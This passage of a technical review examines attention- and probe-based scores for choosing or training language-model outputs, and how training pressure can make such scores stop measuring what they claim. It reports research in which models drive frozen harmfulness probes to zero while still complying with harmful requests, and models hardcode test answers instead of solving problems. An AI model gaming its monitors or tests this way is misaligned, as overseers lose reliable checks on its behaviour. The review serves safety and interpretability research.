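These figures need some caution because the paper is inconsistent. Its text gives the Qwen drop on GPQA-Diamond as 3.86 points, but the detailed results in its appendix average out to a drop of 1.2 points, from 58.4 to 57.2 percent. The text also says that blocking attention between steps lowered Phi's accuracy by 6.9 points, while the table shows 0.2. On GSM8K, Qwen's selected answers are right 36.4 percent of the time in the main tables and 96.4 percent in the appendix. The appendix is more plausible, since school mathematics is easy for a model like Qwen3-8B. Averaged over all three models, the appendix figures show a loss of 1.2 points from shuffling and 1.6 from using the small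 scorer. The main finding therefore holds, but the large exception may not be real.

Two further tests used only Qwen's solutions to MATH-500. Having GPT-4o-mini reword every sentence separately lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points, which is one problem. Scoring only the first 5,000 to 10,000 characters of each solution worked about as well as scoring all of it, although the solutions averaged 22,000 characters. (The paper gives the cut-off in characters in one place and in tokens in another.)

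### How much of the gain survives

Accuracy can also stay stable because the score was contributing little before the reasoning was broken. The answers selected from Qwen's candidates on MATH-500 were right about 95 percent of the time, so most of the candidates were probably right too, and almost any selection rule would have done well. Kim and Kim give the accuracy of a random choice in only one case, Phi on GPQA-Diamond. Random choice was right 23.9 percent of the time there, while selection by the undisturbed scores reached 21.7 percent in the main table, so the score gave no benefit that breaking the reasoning could remove.

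A better measure is the share of the improvement from selection that survives the disruption. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed or replaced parts of the reward model's input and then used its scores for best-of-N. They also report accuracy without selection, so this share can be calculated for reward models. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, with a different reward model in each column.

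| What the reward model read | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 16 candidates | Llama-3.2-1B, 8 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no selection) | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 |
| Solution without the question | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| Question and second half of solution | 65.5 | 32.2 |
| Question and first half of solution | 64.6 | 32.6 |
| Solution with another problem's question | 65.4 | 24.0 |

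Removing the question reduced Qwen's gain from selection by 0.4 points, about a fifth of the original 2.1. It reduced Llama's gain by 3.0 points, from an original 10.4. Pairing each solution with the wrong question eliminated Llama's gain.

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess whether a text is consistent, rather than whether the solution follows from the question. Their results also show that removing part of the input and replacing it test different things. A solution usually repeats the numbers in the question, so a reward model can still score it without the question, but the score changes when the question and the solution conflict. A test of an attention score should therefore include a run with the wrong article as well as a run with no article.

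### A score for the connections alone

If ordinary confidence mixes fluency with sound connections between steps, subtracting the fluency might leave a better score. Kim and Kim propose

$$R_{\text{contrast}} = R - \alpha \hat{R}$$

where $R$ is the ordinary score, $\hat{R}$ is the score with the steps cut off from one another, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 in their main test. For example, if one solution has an ordinary score of 10 and a disconnected score of 9, its contrastive score is 5.5. A solution with scores of 9.5 and 6 gets 6.5 and wins, because it loses more of its confidence when the steps are separated.

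According to the text, this contrastive version of self-certainty raised average accuracy from 38.7 to 39.1 percent. But in the table of results, the contrastive score did worse than ordinary self-certainty on undisturbed solutions in all five benchmarks, by between 0.05 and 1.3 points. A separate comparison of values of $\alpha$ is consistent with the table. For all three models, accuracy was lower at $\alpha = 0.5$ than at $\alpha = 0$, which is ordinary self-certainty.

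The contrastive score is meant to measure the connections in the reasoning, so breaking the reasoning should also reduce its accuracy more than self-certainty's. But shuffling lowered average accuracy by 1.0 point with the contrastive score and 1.3 with self-certainty, and the small scorer lowered it by 1.8 points with the contrastive score and 2.3 with self-certainty. The idea may still be sound, but these results don't support it.

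### Untranslated sentences with nearly perfect attention

The clearest documented case of bad outputs getting high attention scores comes from machine translation. *Debugging Neural Machine Translations* (Rikters, 2018) describes a tool that sorted translations by the attention confidence score Rikters had developed with Fishel. Users who looked at the highest-scoring translations kept finding sentences that the system had not translated at all.

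Copying gets a high score because each output word attends to the identical source word, so every source word receives a total weight of about 1 and hardly any attention is scattered. One system was supposed to translate "Kepler measures spin rates of stars in Pleiades cluster" into Latvian but returned the English sentence unchanged. The three parts of the score were 100, 98.8 and 98.9 percent, and the overall confidence was 95.4 percent.

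Rikters added a penalty for similarity between the source and the translation, which applies when the similarity $S$ is at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Slightly simplified, it is

$$OP = (0.8 + 0.01L)\,(5S - 2)\,(0.7 + S)\,\tan S$$

where $L$ is the length of the translation. For a ten-word translation, the penalty is about 0.3 when $S$ is 0.5 and about 7.1 for a complete copy. It grows with length because a short sentence made up mostly of names can look much the same in both languages. (As printed, the formula turns negative when $S$ is between 0.3 and 0.4, so it slightly rewards moderate copying.) The penalty cut the confidence of the Kepler sentence to 25.0 percent.

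In another example, two systems translated "they did so just in time as Hindes emerged". One produced a weak Latvian translation that turned Hindes into Hindus, with a confidence of 53.1 percent. The other changed "they" to "it" and copied the rest of the English. With the penalty, the copy scored 28.6 percent and lost. Rikters notes that its original score would have been close to 100 percent, so selecting by that score would have returned the English sentence.

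Nobody had trained these systems to get a high attention score. Rikters suggests looking for the cause of the copying in the training data, which may pair some source sentences with identical "translations". Best-of-N selection by attention score would make copying more common, since a copy scores higher than nearly any real translation.

The repair compares the words of the two sentences because the attention weights alone weren't enough to distinguish a copy from an excellent literal translation. It would be harder to apply to summaries. A similarity penalty would lower the score of a summary that repeats a long irrelevant passage, but it would also lower the score of one that repeats a single sentence from the article and may be accurate and useful.

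### Subtracting the attention that a meaningless query attracts

Another repair works on the attention weights themselves. It comes from search, where a program first retrieves a list of documents and a language model then puts them in order. Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024), in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*, give the model all the documents followed by the query, and rank each document by the attention it receives from the query. They then replace the query with "N/A", measure the attention again and subtract it:

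$$S(d) = \sum_{j \in d} \left( s_{j,\,\text{query}} - s_{j,\,\text{N/A}} \right)$$

Here $s_j$ is the attention that token $j$ of document $d$ receives, averaged over the query's tokens and summed over all attention heads. Tokens whose difference is unusually far below the document's average are left out. The second measurement adds about 30 percent to the computation.

Since "N/A" contains no question, the attention a document receives from it can't reflect relevance. Suppose the first document in the list receives 0.30 from the real query and 0.25 from "N/A", while the eighth receives 0.20 and 0.08. Subtracting the "N/A" attention gives calibrated scores of 0.05 for the first document and 0.12 for the eighth, so the eighth scores higher even though it receives less attention from the real query.

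Chen and colleagues found that "N/A" drew extra attention to documents near the beginning and end of the list, and to titles, names and punctuation, some of which may be attention sinks. Subtracting this attention improved the rankings as measured by nDCG, which runs here from 0 to 100 and gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. With Llama-3.1-8B, nDCG rose from 71.3 to 76.1 on scientific claims and from 28.8 to 38.1 on questions about finance.

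The subtraction removes only part of the effect of position. In *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking*, Karypis, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues (2026) scored the same documents in five different orders. The subtraction raised the average Kendall's τ between the original ranking and the others from 0.18–0.29 to 0.30–0.49, depending on the model and dataset. A ranking that ignored position would have a τ of 1.

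Using "N/A" also doesn't remove attention to words that resemble the query, because "N/A" contains none of them. For the query "Give me all launch pads operated by NASA", Chen and colleagues' method ranked a general definition of a launch pad first and an actual NASA launch site sixteenth. They warn that website owners could insert phrases to raise their ranking. *ReAttn* (Tian, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weight of query words that appear in many of the documents and favors documents whose attention is less concentrated. With two Llama models, this raised average nDCG by only 0.7 to 0.9 points.

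Calibration can also remove the signal it should preserve. Karypis and colleagues gave each query a long instruction describing the user and what they needed. The standard method keeps this instruction when it replaces the query with "N/A", so the model still attends to the relevant documents in the supposedly meaningless run. With Gemma-3-4B, nDCG (now on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.578 without calibration and 0.275 with it. Leaving the instruction out of the "N/A" run raised nDCG to 0.825. The standard calibration worked well with short instructions that were the same for every query.

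Calibration also does not determine which heads to use. *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking* (Tian, Mo and colleagues, 2026) compared two published ways of selecting heads for Llama-3.1-8B. One did better on average across general search tasks and the other across tasks that need more reasoning.

Choosing among outputs would need a different baseline. All eight summaries are about the same article, so subtracting the attention that "N/A" gives the article lowers every score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. A developer could instead place each summary after an unrelated article of the same length and subtract the attention it gives that article. If a summary gives 0.60 of its attention to its own article and 0.55 to the unrelated one, most of its score has little to do with the article's content. Subtracting leaves it with 0.05, while a summary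 with 0.55 and 0.35 would have 0.20 and rank higher.

This would probably reduce the advantage of a summary whose punctuation or style draws attention to any article. It would not detect copying, and might favor it, because a copied passage closely matches its own article and hardly matches the unrelated article.

### Ablating the winners

The most direct check on an attention score is whether the outputs it selects depend on the attended text more than unselected outputs do. A developer could generate 64 summaries of each article and find the highest-scoring one among the first 1, 4, 16 and 64. The first summary alone involves no selection, so it serves as the baseline. For each selected summary, the developer would delete the article sentences that received the most attention and calculate $\Delta$, the fall in the summary's log-probability divided by its number of tokens. This is the top-k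 drop, which *ContextCite* (2024) also uses, adjusted so that long summaries don't show a larger drop merely because they contain more tokens. Deleting the same number of random sentences would show whether the summary depends more on the attended sentences than on others, and deleting the whole article would show how much it depends on the article overall.

Testing several values of N is more informative than testing one. The jointly normal model predicts how much the winners' average $\Delta$ will rise with N, given the correlation between the attention score and $\Delta$ among summaries of the same article. The developer can estimate that correlation from unselected summaries and compare the predicted rise with the winners' measured average $\Delta$. If that average levels off or falls as N grows while the attention score keeps rising, the highest scores come from something other than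 dependence on the article.

Anyone who can already generate the candidates can run this test. With 500 articles, it requires 32,000 summaries, but each kind of deletion adds at most 2,000 runs, because only the winning summaries need testing.

A limited search found no study that has done this for an attention score. The closest is *SelfCite* (2025), which uses deletion to choose citations. For each statement in a finished answer, the model proposes several sets of source sentences. The program keeps the set $E$ with the highest value of

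$$\log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

where $r$ is the statement, $C$ is the full source text and $C \setminus E$ is that text without the cited sentences. A good citation makes the statement likely by itself and unlikely when it is missing. But here deletion supplies the selection score instead of checking one, and the answer's text never changes.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *CRoS* that deleting steps from a chain of reasoning also removes information, so a drop in the answer's probability need not mean that the model relied on the reasoning. They shuffle the steps instead, which preserves the content of each one, and measure how far the answer's probability falls. Their objection matters less for summaries, because there deletion is meant to remove the article's information. Deletion can still leave a disjointed article that makes any summary less likely.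 Comparing winners with unselected summaries cancels some of this effect, as long as the disruption affects both about equally.

A copied passage would also pass the test easily. It is very likely when the article is present and very unlikely when it is missing, so its $\Delta$ would be among the highest, even if it is a useless summary. People would therefore have to grade the quality of the same winners at each value of N.

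## Training with rewards computed from attention

Training on an attention score lets the model adapt to the score, unlike choosing among a fixed model's outputs. Most of the experiments below use reinforcement learning, one of the four degrees of pressure on a score. One experiment applies the strongest degree by sending gradients through the attention weights.

How much optimization pressure training puts on the attention score depends on how the method uses the score. Some methods use attention to decide which parts of a correct answer get credit, while others reward a high attention score directly.

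### Credit and reward

Many of these methods build on GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several answers to one prompt, and each answer gets a reward, such as 1 if correct and 0 if not. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided in some versions by the spread of the rewards. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a good step gets no more credit than the filler around it.

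A credit method multiplies the advantage of each token $t$ by a factor $\gamma_t$ that depends on attention, while a reward method adds an attention score $S$ to the correctness reward $R$:

$$\text{credit: } A_t = \gamma_t\,(R - \bar{R}) \qquad\qquad \text{reward: } A = (R + S) - \overline{(R + S)}$$

The bars stand for averages over the group. Suppose a model gives two wrong answers with attention scores of 0.8 and 0.2. If correctness is the only reward, both advantages are 0 and stay 0 when multiplied. If the attention score is added to the reward, the advantages become 0.3 and −0.3, and training makes the first wrong answer more likely. Credit methods therefore keep correctness as the goal, while reward methods add a second goal, which can become the only one that affects training when the answers are all correct or all wrong.

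### Extra credit for tokens that attract attention

*Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used two attention signals to assign credit to tokens. The first is how much attention a token receives from tokens 10 to 50 places later, measured in heads that attend far back. The second is how sharply the attention distance changes from one token to the next, measured in heads that attend mostly to nearby text. A sharp change tends to mark the start of a new phrase. Training multiplied the advantage by 1.5 for the top 40 percent of tokens. A version that combined the two signals shifted part of the bonus from some heavily attended tokens to the tokens that opened their phrases.

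The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Countdown (an arithmetic puzzle), on questions from many fields, and on five mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3-8B.

| Tokens with extra credit | Countdown | General questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 52.6 | 48.0 | 39.4 |
| Random | 55.0 | 47.8 | 39.6 |
| Those the model was least sure of | 57.7 | 48.0 | 40.1 |
| Starts of phrases | 59.9 | 50.0 | 41.3 |
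| Heavily attended later | 60.4 | 49.6 | 42.1 |
| Combined | 63.1 | 50.1 | 43.2 |

The random control raised the Countdown score by 2.4 points without using any information about the tokens. It added almost nothing on mathematics, so the attention signals probably account for most of the gain there. Giving the bonus to the bottom 40 percent of tokens instead brought no improvement.

Before training, Li and colleagues tested whether heavily attended tokens influence what follows. In answers to 70 mathematics problems, they replaced single tokens and let the model continue. The new continuation shared fewer words with the original when the replaced token was heavily attended (an overlap of 0.53) than when it was little attended (0.63). They recomputed attention with the updated model throughout training, but in the paper's main text they do not report repeating this test on the trained models.

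The bonus also introduces a slight bias because it applies only to positive advantages. Suppose a heavily attended phrase appears in a correct answer with an advantage of 0.5 and in a wrong one with an advantage of −0.5. These would normally cancel, but the bonus raises the first to 0.75, so the phrase becomes more likely. Training could therefore slowly favor phrases that attract attention, though only if they also appear in correct answers.

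### Cutting the steps that the final answer ignores

In *ATTNPO*, Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026) used attention to shorten a model's reasoning. They started with 300 fairly easy mathematics problems, had three other language models label each reasoning step as essential or redundant, and kept only the labels all three agreed on. They then looked for attention heads that gave essential steps more attention while the model wrote its final solution. They tested two distilled DeepSeek R1 models. The best head gave an essential step more attention than a redundant one in 95 percent of pairs for one model and 96 percent for the other, but most heads did no better than chance.

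Wrong answers earn nothing in this method, and correct answers earn less the longer they are. Attention from the three best heads then adjusts the credit within correct answers. In a short correct answer, which has a positive advantage, steps with little attention get less credit. In a long correct answer, which has a negative advantage, steps with a lot of attention escape the penalty. The dividing line is

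$$S_{\text{base}} = p^2 \cdot \frac{\text{length of final solution}}{\text{length of whole response}}$$

where $p$ is the share of sampled answers that are correct. For a 400-token solution in a 4,000-token response, the line is 0.1 if every answer is correct and 0.025 if half are. A step whose tokens each receive a total attention of 0.05 thus counts as redundant on the easy problem and essential on the hard one. (The paper says the reduction in credit starts later for hard problems, but its formula delays it for easy ones.)

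The fairest baseline is the same length penalty without attention. The table gives average accuracy and length on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 8,005 | 70.2 | 6,561 |
| Length penalty | 62.2 | 4,046 | 73.7 | 4,233 |
| Length penalty with attention credit | 61.8 | 3,114 | 73.1 | 2,922 |

The paper emphasizes a gain of 7.3 points over the original small model, but the length penalty alone gained 7.7. Adding attention credit cut length by a further 23 to 31 percent and lost about half a point. A heavier length penalty might not have achieved the same cut with as small a loss, because doubling the penalty on the 7B model severely reduced accuracy even without attention credit.

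Nie and colleagues repeated the ranking test on every head after 500 and 1,000 training steps, and the results correlated at 0.88 to 0.93 with those from before training. But they ran this check on models trained with the length penalty alone, so it doesn't show what happens once attention affects the credit. A high correlation over all heads could also hide a change in the three that matter.

They also removed 30 percent of the reasoning steps from correct solutions to hard competition problems. Removing the steps with the most attention hurt the final answers, while removing those with the least had little effect. This is good evidence that the score tracked influence, but they report this test for the original models, not the ones trained with attention credit.

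### Between credit and reward

*AttnSR* (2026) trains agents that complete a task over many steps, such as finding and cleaning an object in a simulated house. It traces attention back from the final step and gives each earlier step $k$ an additional reward:

$$s_k = 0.25\, C\,(R - \bar{R})\, p_k$$

$R$ is the outcome of the task, $\bar{R}$ is a running average of outcomes, and $p_k$ is the step's share of the traced attention. $C$ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when attention to earlier steps is strong, concentrated and consistent across layers. A failed attempt cannot earn a positive bonus. But the size of the bonus depends on attention, so an agent could gain slightly by concentrating its attention when it succeeds and scattering it when it fails. The paper acknowledges that the additional rewards may change which behavior earns the most reward.

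With Qwen2.5-7B, success on 274 household tasks rose from 91.2 to 97.1 percent. A control that gave later steps larger bonuses, regardless of attention, reached 92.3 percent. The control also lacked $C$, so the two versions differ in more than where the bonus goes. Each result comes from a single training run. Performance on a shopping task did not clearly improve.

### Rewarding reasoning that the answer needs

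*AtManRL* (Höth, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) uses the attention-based score itself as a reward, aiming to stop models from writing reasoning that has no effect on the answer. For each answer, the method suppresses attention to the reasoning and then measures how much of that attention has to be restored.

It does this with a mask, a set of numbers added to the scaled query-key scores of the reasoning tokens. All the numbers start at −0.4 and are multiplied by 10 before use, so each reasoning token's attention falls by a factor of about 55 relative to the prompt's tokens. With the model's parameters fixed, 200 optimization steps then adjust the mask to make the correct answer likely again. Tokens that the answer needs should move back toward 0, and filler should stay near −0.4. The importance score is the average over the mask, and the total reward is

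$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{correct}} + R_{\text{importance}}$$

where $R_{\text{correct}}$ is 0 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. As long as importance stays between 0 and 1, a wrong answer can't score higher than a correct one. When all eight sampled answers are correct, however, importance alone decides which of them training reinforces.

The printed formula for importance doesn't match this description. It divides each mask value by −0.4, so a token that stays suppressed counts as 1 and a fully restored token counts as 0. If the code does the same, training rewarded reasoning that the answer did not need. The results fit the description better than the formula, because the trained model wrote less filler, and filler would lower the score as described.

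The baseline was the same model, Llama-3.2-3B, trained for correctness alone. Pass@4 is the percentage of problems for which at least one of four answers was correct, out of 1,000 problems from each benchmark. (MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.)

| Benchmark | Training | Reasoning tokens | Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Correctness only | 186.6 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K | With importance | 104.4 | 89.6 |
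| MMLU | Correctness only | 240.0 | 78.5 |
| MMLU | With importance | 129.5 | 78.6 |

Reasoning became 44 to 46 percent shorter with almost no change in pass@4, although pass@4 could stay the same even if single answers became less accurate. On GSM8K, numbers rose from 11.4 to 16.8 percent of the tokens, and common words such as "the" became rarer. The mix of words hardly changed on MMLU.

Höth and colleagues don't report the importance score after training, so it isn't clear that training raised it. Even if it did, the answers may not depend more on the reasoning. Suppose a 100-token chain of reasoning contains 10 tokens that the answer needs. The intended score is 0.10. Deleting 50 tokens of filler doubles it to 0.20, though the answer still depends on the same 10 tokens. The reward may therefore act mostly as a length penalty, and they didn't compare it with an ordinary length penalty.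 A model could also work out the answer internally, write it at the end of a brief chain and copy it into the final answer. The copied token would be important, but the steps before it might not be.

This method doesn't rely on particular heads keeping their meaning, because it fits a new mask to the current model for every answer. But the researchers didn't ablate the reasoning after training to check whether the answers had come to depend on it more, and they leave tests of faithfulness to future work. They also warn that the reward may discourage a model from going back to correct its mistakes.

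### Rewarding attention to an image

Usman and colleagues suggested using their selection score, the share of attention on an image, as a training reward. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) had already tried a similar reward, which brought little or no gain and noticeably worsened performance on some tasks. The paper suggests that attending more to an image doesn't mean using it better, and that pushing attention far above its usual range may disrupt the model.

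Other rewards specify where the attention should go, some of them crudely. *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) rewards the share of attention on pixels that aren't white, so attention to an irrelevant label is rewarded as much as attention to the relevant part of a diagram. The reward in *Do MLLMs Really See It* (2026) adds a score for attention to a target region and a score for correct formatting, but has no term for a correct answer. *GRIT* (2026) counts attention only when the answer is correct, so attention to the right place can't make up for a wrong answer.

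*Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) points out that these rewards change attention only indirectly, by making some texts more likely than others. In *Attend to Evidence* (2026), Hu, Wang and colleagues train the attention weights directly by adding a small penalty for the distance between the model's attention within the image and the regions that contain the evidence. The penalty applies only to correct answers. Across three models, average accuracy on 11 benchmarks was 2.5 to 3.1 points higher than with the same training without the penalty.

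Training with rewards computed from attention is the strongest kind of pressure, yet it can improve a model when the target is well chosen. But it also makes attention a weaker check on the model afterward. Hu and colleagues found that, before this training, answers with poorly placed attention were more likely to contain invented details. Because the training directly rewarded well-placed attention, that relationship may no longer hold.

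### Keeping the score up to date

Attention heads are likely to change during training. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that training for complex reasoning creates new specialized heads, so a set of heads chosen before training would not include them.

Han, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think*, deal with this by periodically retraining a small scoring network on new answers. They train the network to score correct answers to a question above wrong ones, using the language model's attention weights and hidden states, and add its score to the advantage during reinforcement learning. Adding the score to GRPO raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 33.4 to 34.8 percent for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 45.5 to 45.7 percent for a 4-billion-parameter one.

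The network's accuracy may depend little on attention. On the smaller model, it ranked pairs of answers correctly 78.6 percent of the time, and 62.5 percent when Han and colleagues shuffled the attention. But they had trained it to give shuffled attention a low score. Without that part of the training, it was right 76.4 percent of the time, and shuffling lowered this by only 0.3 points. The network therefore seems to get nearly all of its accuracy from hidden states alone, which makes its reward similar to one from a probe.

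The weight given to the score may also matter. On AMC, a set of competition problems, accuracy was 39.7 percent with GRPO alone, 42.5 percent with a weight of 0.3 on the score, and 39.7 percent with a weight of 0.5. The benchmark is small, so these differences may be noise, but the drop at 0.5 is also consistent with a large reward for the score competing with correctness.

Refitting a score keeps it predictive of correct answers but doesn't show that it still measures influence. To test that, researchers would need to select heads again in the trained model and compare them with the original ones. They would also need to remove the highest-scoring reasoning steps, both before and after training, and check whether the answers change. Removing steps is the more reliable test, because *Learning What Matters* (2026) found that models from separate training runs solved the same simple tasks using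 the same evidence, even though their attention differed.

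## Training on probes of internal activations

Most studies that train on attention scores don't check whether the scores still measure the same thing afterward. Researchers who train on probes check this more often. They can run the old probe on the trained model, fit a new one, and compare both with the model's behavior. Their experiments are the best evidence on whether an internal signal remains reliable after a model is trained on it.

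The probes in these studies use hidden states, not attention weights, to estimate a property such as whether an answer is harmful. But attention heads compute their queries and keys from the hidden states, so training that changes the hidden states can change the attention weights too. The findings should therefore apply at least loosely to attention.

A developer fits a probe to labelled examples and can refit it after the model changes. A developer can also refit scores that give each attention head a coefficient, such as Chuang and colleagues' lookback classifier, but the plain share of attention on an article has no coefficients to refit.

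### Frozen and updated probes

The most direct test is in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), in which researchers in Zurich and Tübingen asked whether probes alone could make a badly behaved model behave well. They used two models that comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with its tendency to refuse removed. For the honesty experiments, they used Qwen3-14B, which reasons before it answers.

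For harmfulness, they fitted the probes to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. The simplest probe gives each token's hidden state $h$ the score $z(h) = w \cdot h + b$, where a positive score means "harmful". They also tried sets of 16 probes, which count a token as harmful if any one of them does. The model then wrote new answers, and training reduced the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_t \sum_k \max\big(0,\ 1 + z_k(h_t)\big) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

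where $n$ is the number of tokens in the answers and $z_k$ is the score from probe $k$. The first term is zero once every probe gives every token a score of −1 or lower. The second penalizes the model for changing its responses to ordinary requests. Gradients flow through the probes into the model's parameters, which is the strongest kind of pressure on a score.

The researchers kept the probes frozen in one version. In the other, they refitted the probes after every training step on the changed model's hidden states for the same labelled answers.

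Harm was measured on 100 harmful requests with StrongREJECT, which rates responses from 0 to 1. With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but both models kept complying with harmful requests, and their harm scores stayed above 0.40 for every type of probe.

Suppose, for example, that a probe gives harmful text an average score of 2 and harmless text an average of −2. If training lowers every score by 4, harmful text scores −2 and adds nothing to the loss. The two kinds of text are as far apart as before, so a new probe with its boundary 4 points lower would separate them equally well. Llama's hidden states moved in roughly this way. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, an essay from March 2026, had predicted something similar, because gradient descent can adjust a single representation much more easily than large parts of a network.

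Updating the probes prevented this. During training, the single linear probe's direction turned by up to about 90 degrees as it adapted to the changing model, and the harm scores fell substantially. At some training steps, the models had low harm scores and kept at least 95 percent of their original performance on general tests.

Training also improved Qwen's honesty on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it has said it believes. Its score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single updated linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes. The researchers picked the training step that scored highest on the same 100 prompts, so these figures are probably a little too high, but luck is unlikely to explain a gain of 0.28.

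The less harmful answers weren't always good. The models explicitly refused at most 1 percent of harmful requests. When asked how to make a bomb, Llama gave a recipe for a chicken dish it called a "bomb dish". Many answers, especially Mistral's, were incoherent, though the answers on the honesty test stayed coherent. A probe for harmfulness doesn't measure usefulness, just as a score for attention to an article doesn't measure how clear a summary is.

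The researchers then fitted new linear probes to the trained models. The table gives the probes' AUROC on held-out labelled text.

| Model and property | Before training | After training on one updated probe | After training on a set of updated probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, honesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

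New probes did about equally well on the models trained with frozen probes. The information was still in the activations, but the frozen probes no longer detected it.

These results are encouraging, but the training was short, at 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty. The probes in the table were also tested on existing labelled text, not on answers that the trained models had written. On data from MASK itself, lies were already hard to detect before training, when honesty probes had an AUROC of 0.73. Training made them only slightly harder to detect, with new probes scoring 0.69 to 0.72. When the researchers replaced the probe with one fitted from scratch after every step, probes worked less well on some of the later layers.

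### Rewards from a frozen copy

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, kept gradients out of the probes. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and wanted Gemma-3-12B to invent fewer facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with access to web search, labelled claims in Gemma's answers, and the researchers trained probes to imitate the labels. (These probes use a small attention mechanism of their own to combine hidden states, but they don't read Gemma's attention weights.)

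One pair of probes finds claims and estimates whether each is false. When a claim looks false, the model decides whether to keep, retract or correct it. Another pair grades the retractions and corrections, and the reward is

$$R = \text{probe score} \times \text{legibility} \times \text{substance}$$

where the original Gemma grades the last two by reading the text. Multiplying the three means that an unreadable correction earns little, even if the probe scores it highly.

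During training, the probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new model's text. Changes to the new model's own hidden states therefore affect its reward only if they change the text it writes.

The full system produced 58 percent fewer invented facts than the original model. Of this reduction, 10 points came from the trained model inventing less to begin with, 13 from fixing individual claims, and 35 from inserting the fixes while the model was still writing, which changed what it wrote next. The system also chose the best of 32 proposed fixes for each flagged claim. Inserting fixes from the untrained model reduced invented facts in context by about 25 percent. Much of the improvement therefore came from monitoring the model as it wrote rather than from training it on probe scores.

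The probes still worked after training, choosing fixes about as successfully from the trained model's hidden states as from the frozen copy's, although Prasad and colleagues tested this in only one run. The trained model also made nearly as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it had not simply become vague. Gemini supplied the training labels and graded the final answers, so its mistakes could affect both, but the researchers checked many of its verdicts by hand.

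In its summary of the work, Goodfire concludes that changing behavior was far easier than changing representations. The experiment doesn't really test this, because the frozen copy removed any reward for changing representations.

Prasad and colleagues also used the probes for best-of-N, choosing among up to 256 proposed fixes from the untrained model. The success rate kept rising with more candidates. At 256, choosing with the probes beat choosing with Gemma's own written grades by nearly 15 percentage points. This is a much harder test than the main attention experiments, which used eight candidates.

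Developers could also use a frozen copy of the original model with attention. The copy would read each new summary, and its attention to the article would determine the reward. But those attention weights would show how the copy reads the summary rather than what the trained model used to write it. They might still help predict accuracy, though they would be weaker evidence of the article's causal influence on the summary.

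### Direct and indirect pressure

Even without a frozen copy, ordinary reinforcement learning sends no gradient through the probe. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, prove this for policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. In simplified form, each sampled answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ moves the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$A(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

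where $A(y)$ is the answer's advantage. A probe penalty changes $A(y)$, but the calculation treats the advantage as a fixed number. The gradient passes only through the probability of the text.

Suppose a model writes two programs that both pass their tests, one honestly and one by cheating. A probe for deception scores the honest program 0.1 and the cheating one 0.8. If the reward is 1 minus half the probe score, the rewards are 0.95 and 0.60, and subtracting their mean gives advantages of 0.175 and −0.175. Training then makes the model more likely to write the honest program and less likely to write the cheating one. Training does not calculate how the hidden states would have to change for the cheating program to score 0.1.

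This indirect pressure is weaker than sending gradients through the probe, but if the model happens to write a cheating program that the probe scores as honest, training still makes that program more likely. The model's hidden states can also change as a side effect of learning to write different text.

Taufeeque and colleagues studied this with programming tasks in which a model could see the test that would grade its work. The model could solve the problem or hardcode the expected answer, writing a program that returns the answer without computing it. A larger penalty from the probe made honest solutions more likely, and so did a larger KL penalty for moving away from the original model. The KL penalty helps because the original model rarely writes hardcoded solutions or the strained explanations that can accompany them. With both penalties high enough, the honest versions of all four models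 in the study passed as many tests as versions trained without any incentive to cheat.

The same distinction separates GRPO rewards for attention from Hu and colleagues' direct penalty on it. It may also explain why studies disagree about whether probes need regular retraining. Taufeeque and colleagues found that retraining made little difference to honesty, but it was essential in the Zurich and Tübingen experiments, where gradients passed through the probe and training could exploit a fixed boundary directly.

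Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried both kinds of pressure on the small model Gemma-3-1B. For indirect pressure, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The model wrote five replies to each toxic comment, and either probes or an ordinary text classifier were used to select the least and most toxic. Before training, 23 percent of the model's replies were toxic.

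| What chose the preferred reply | Toxic replies after training | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 |

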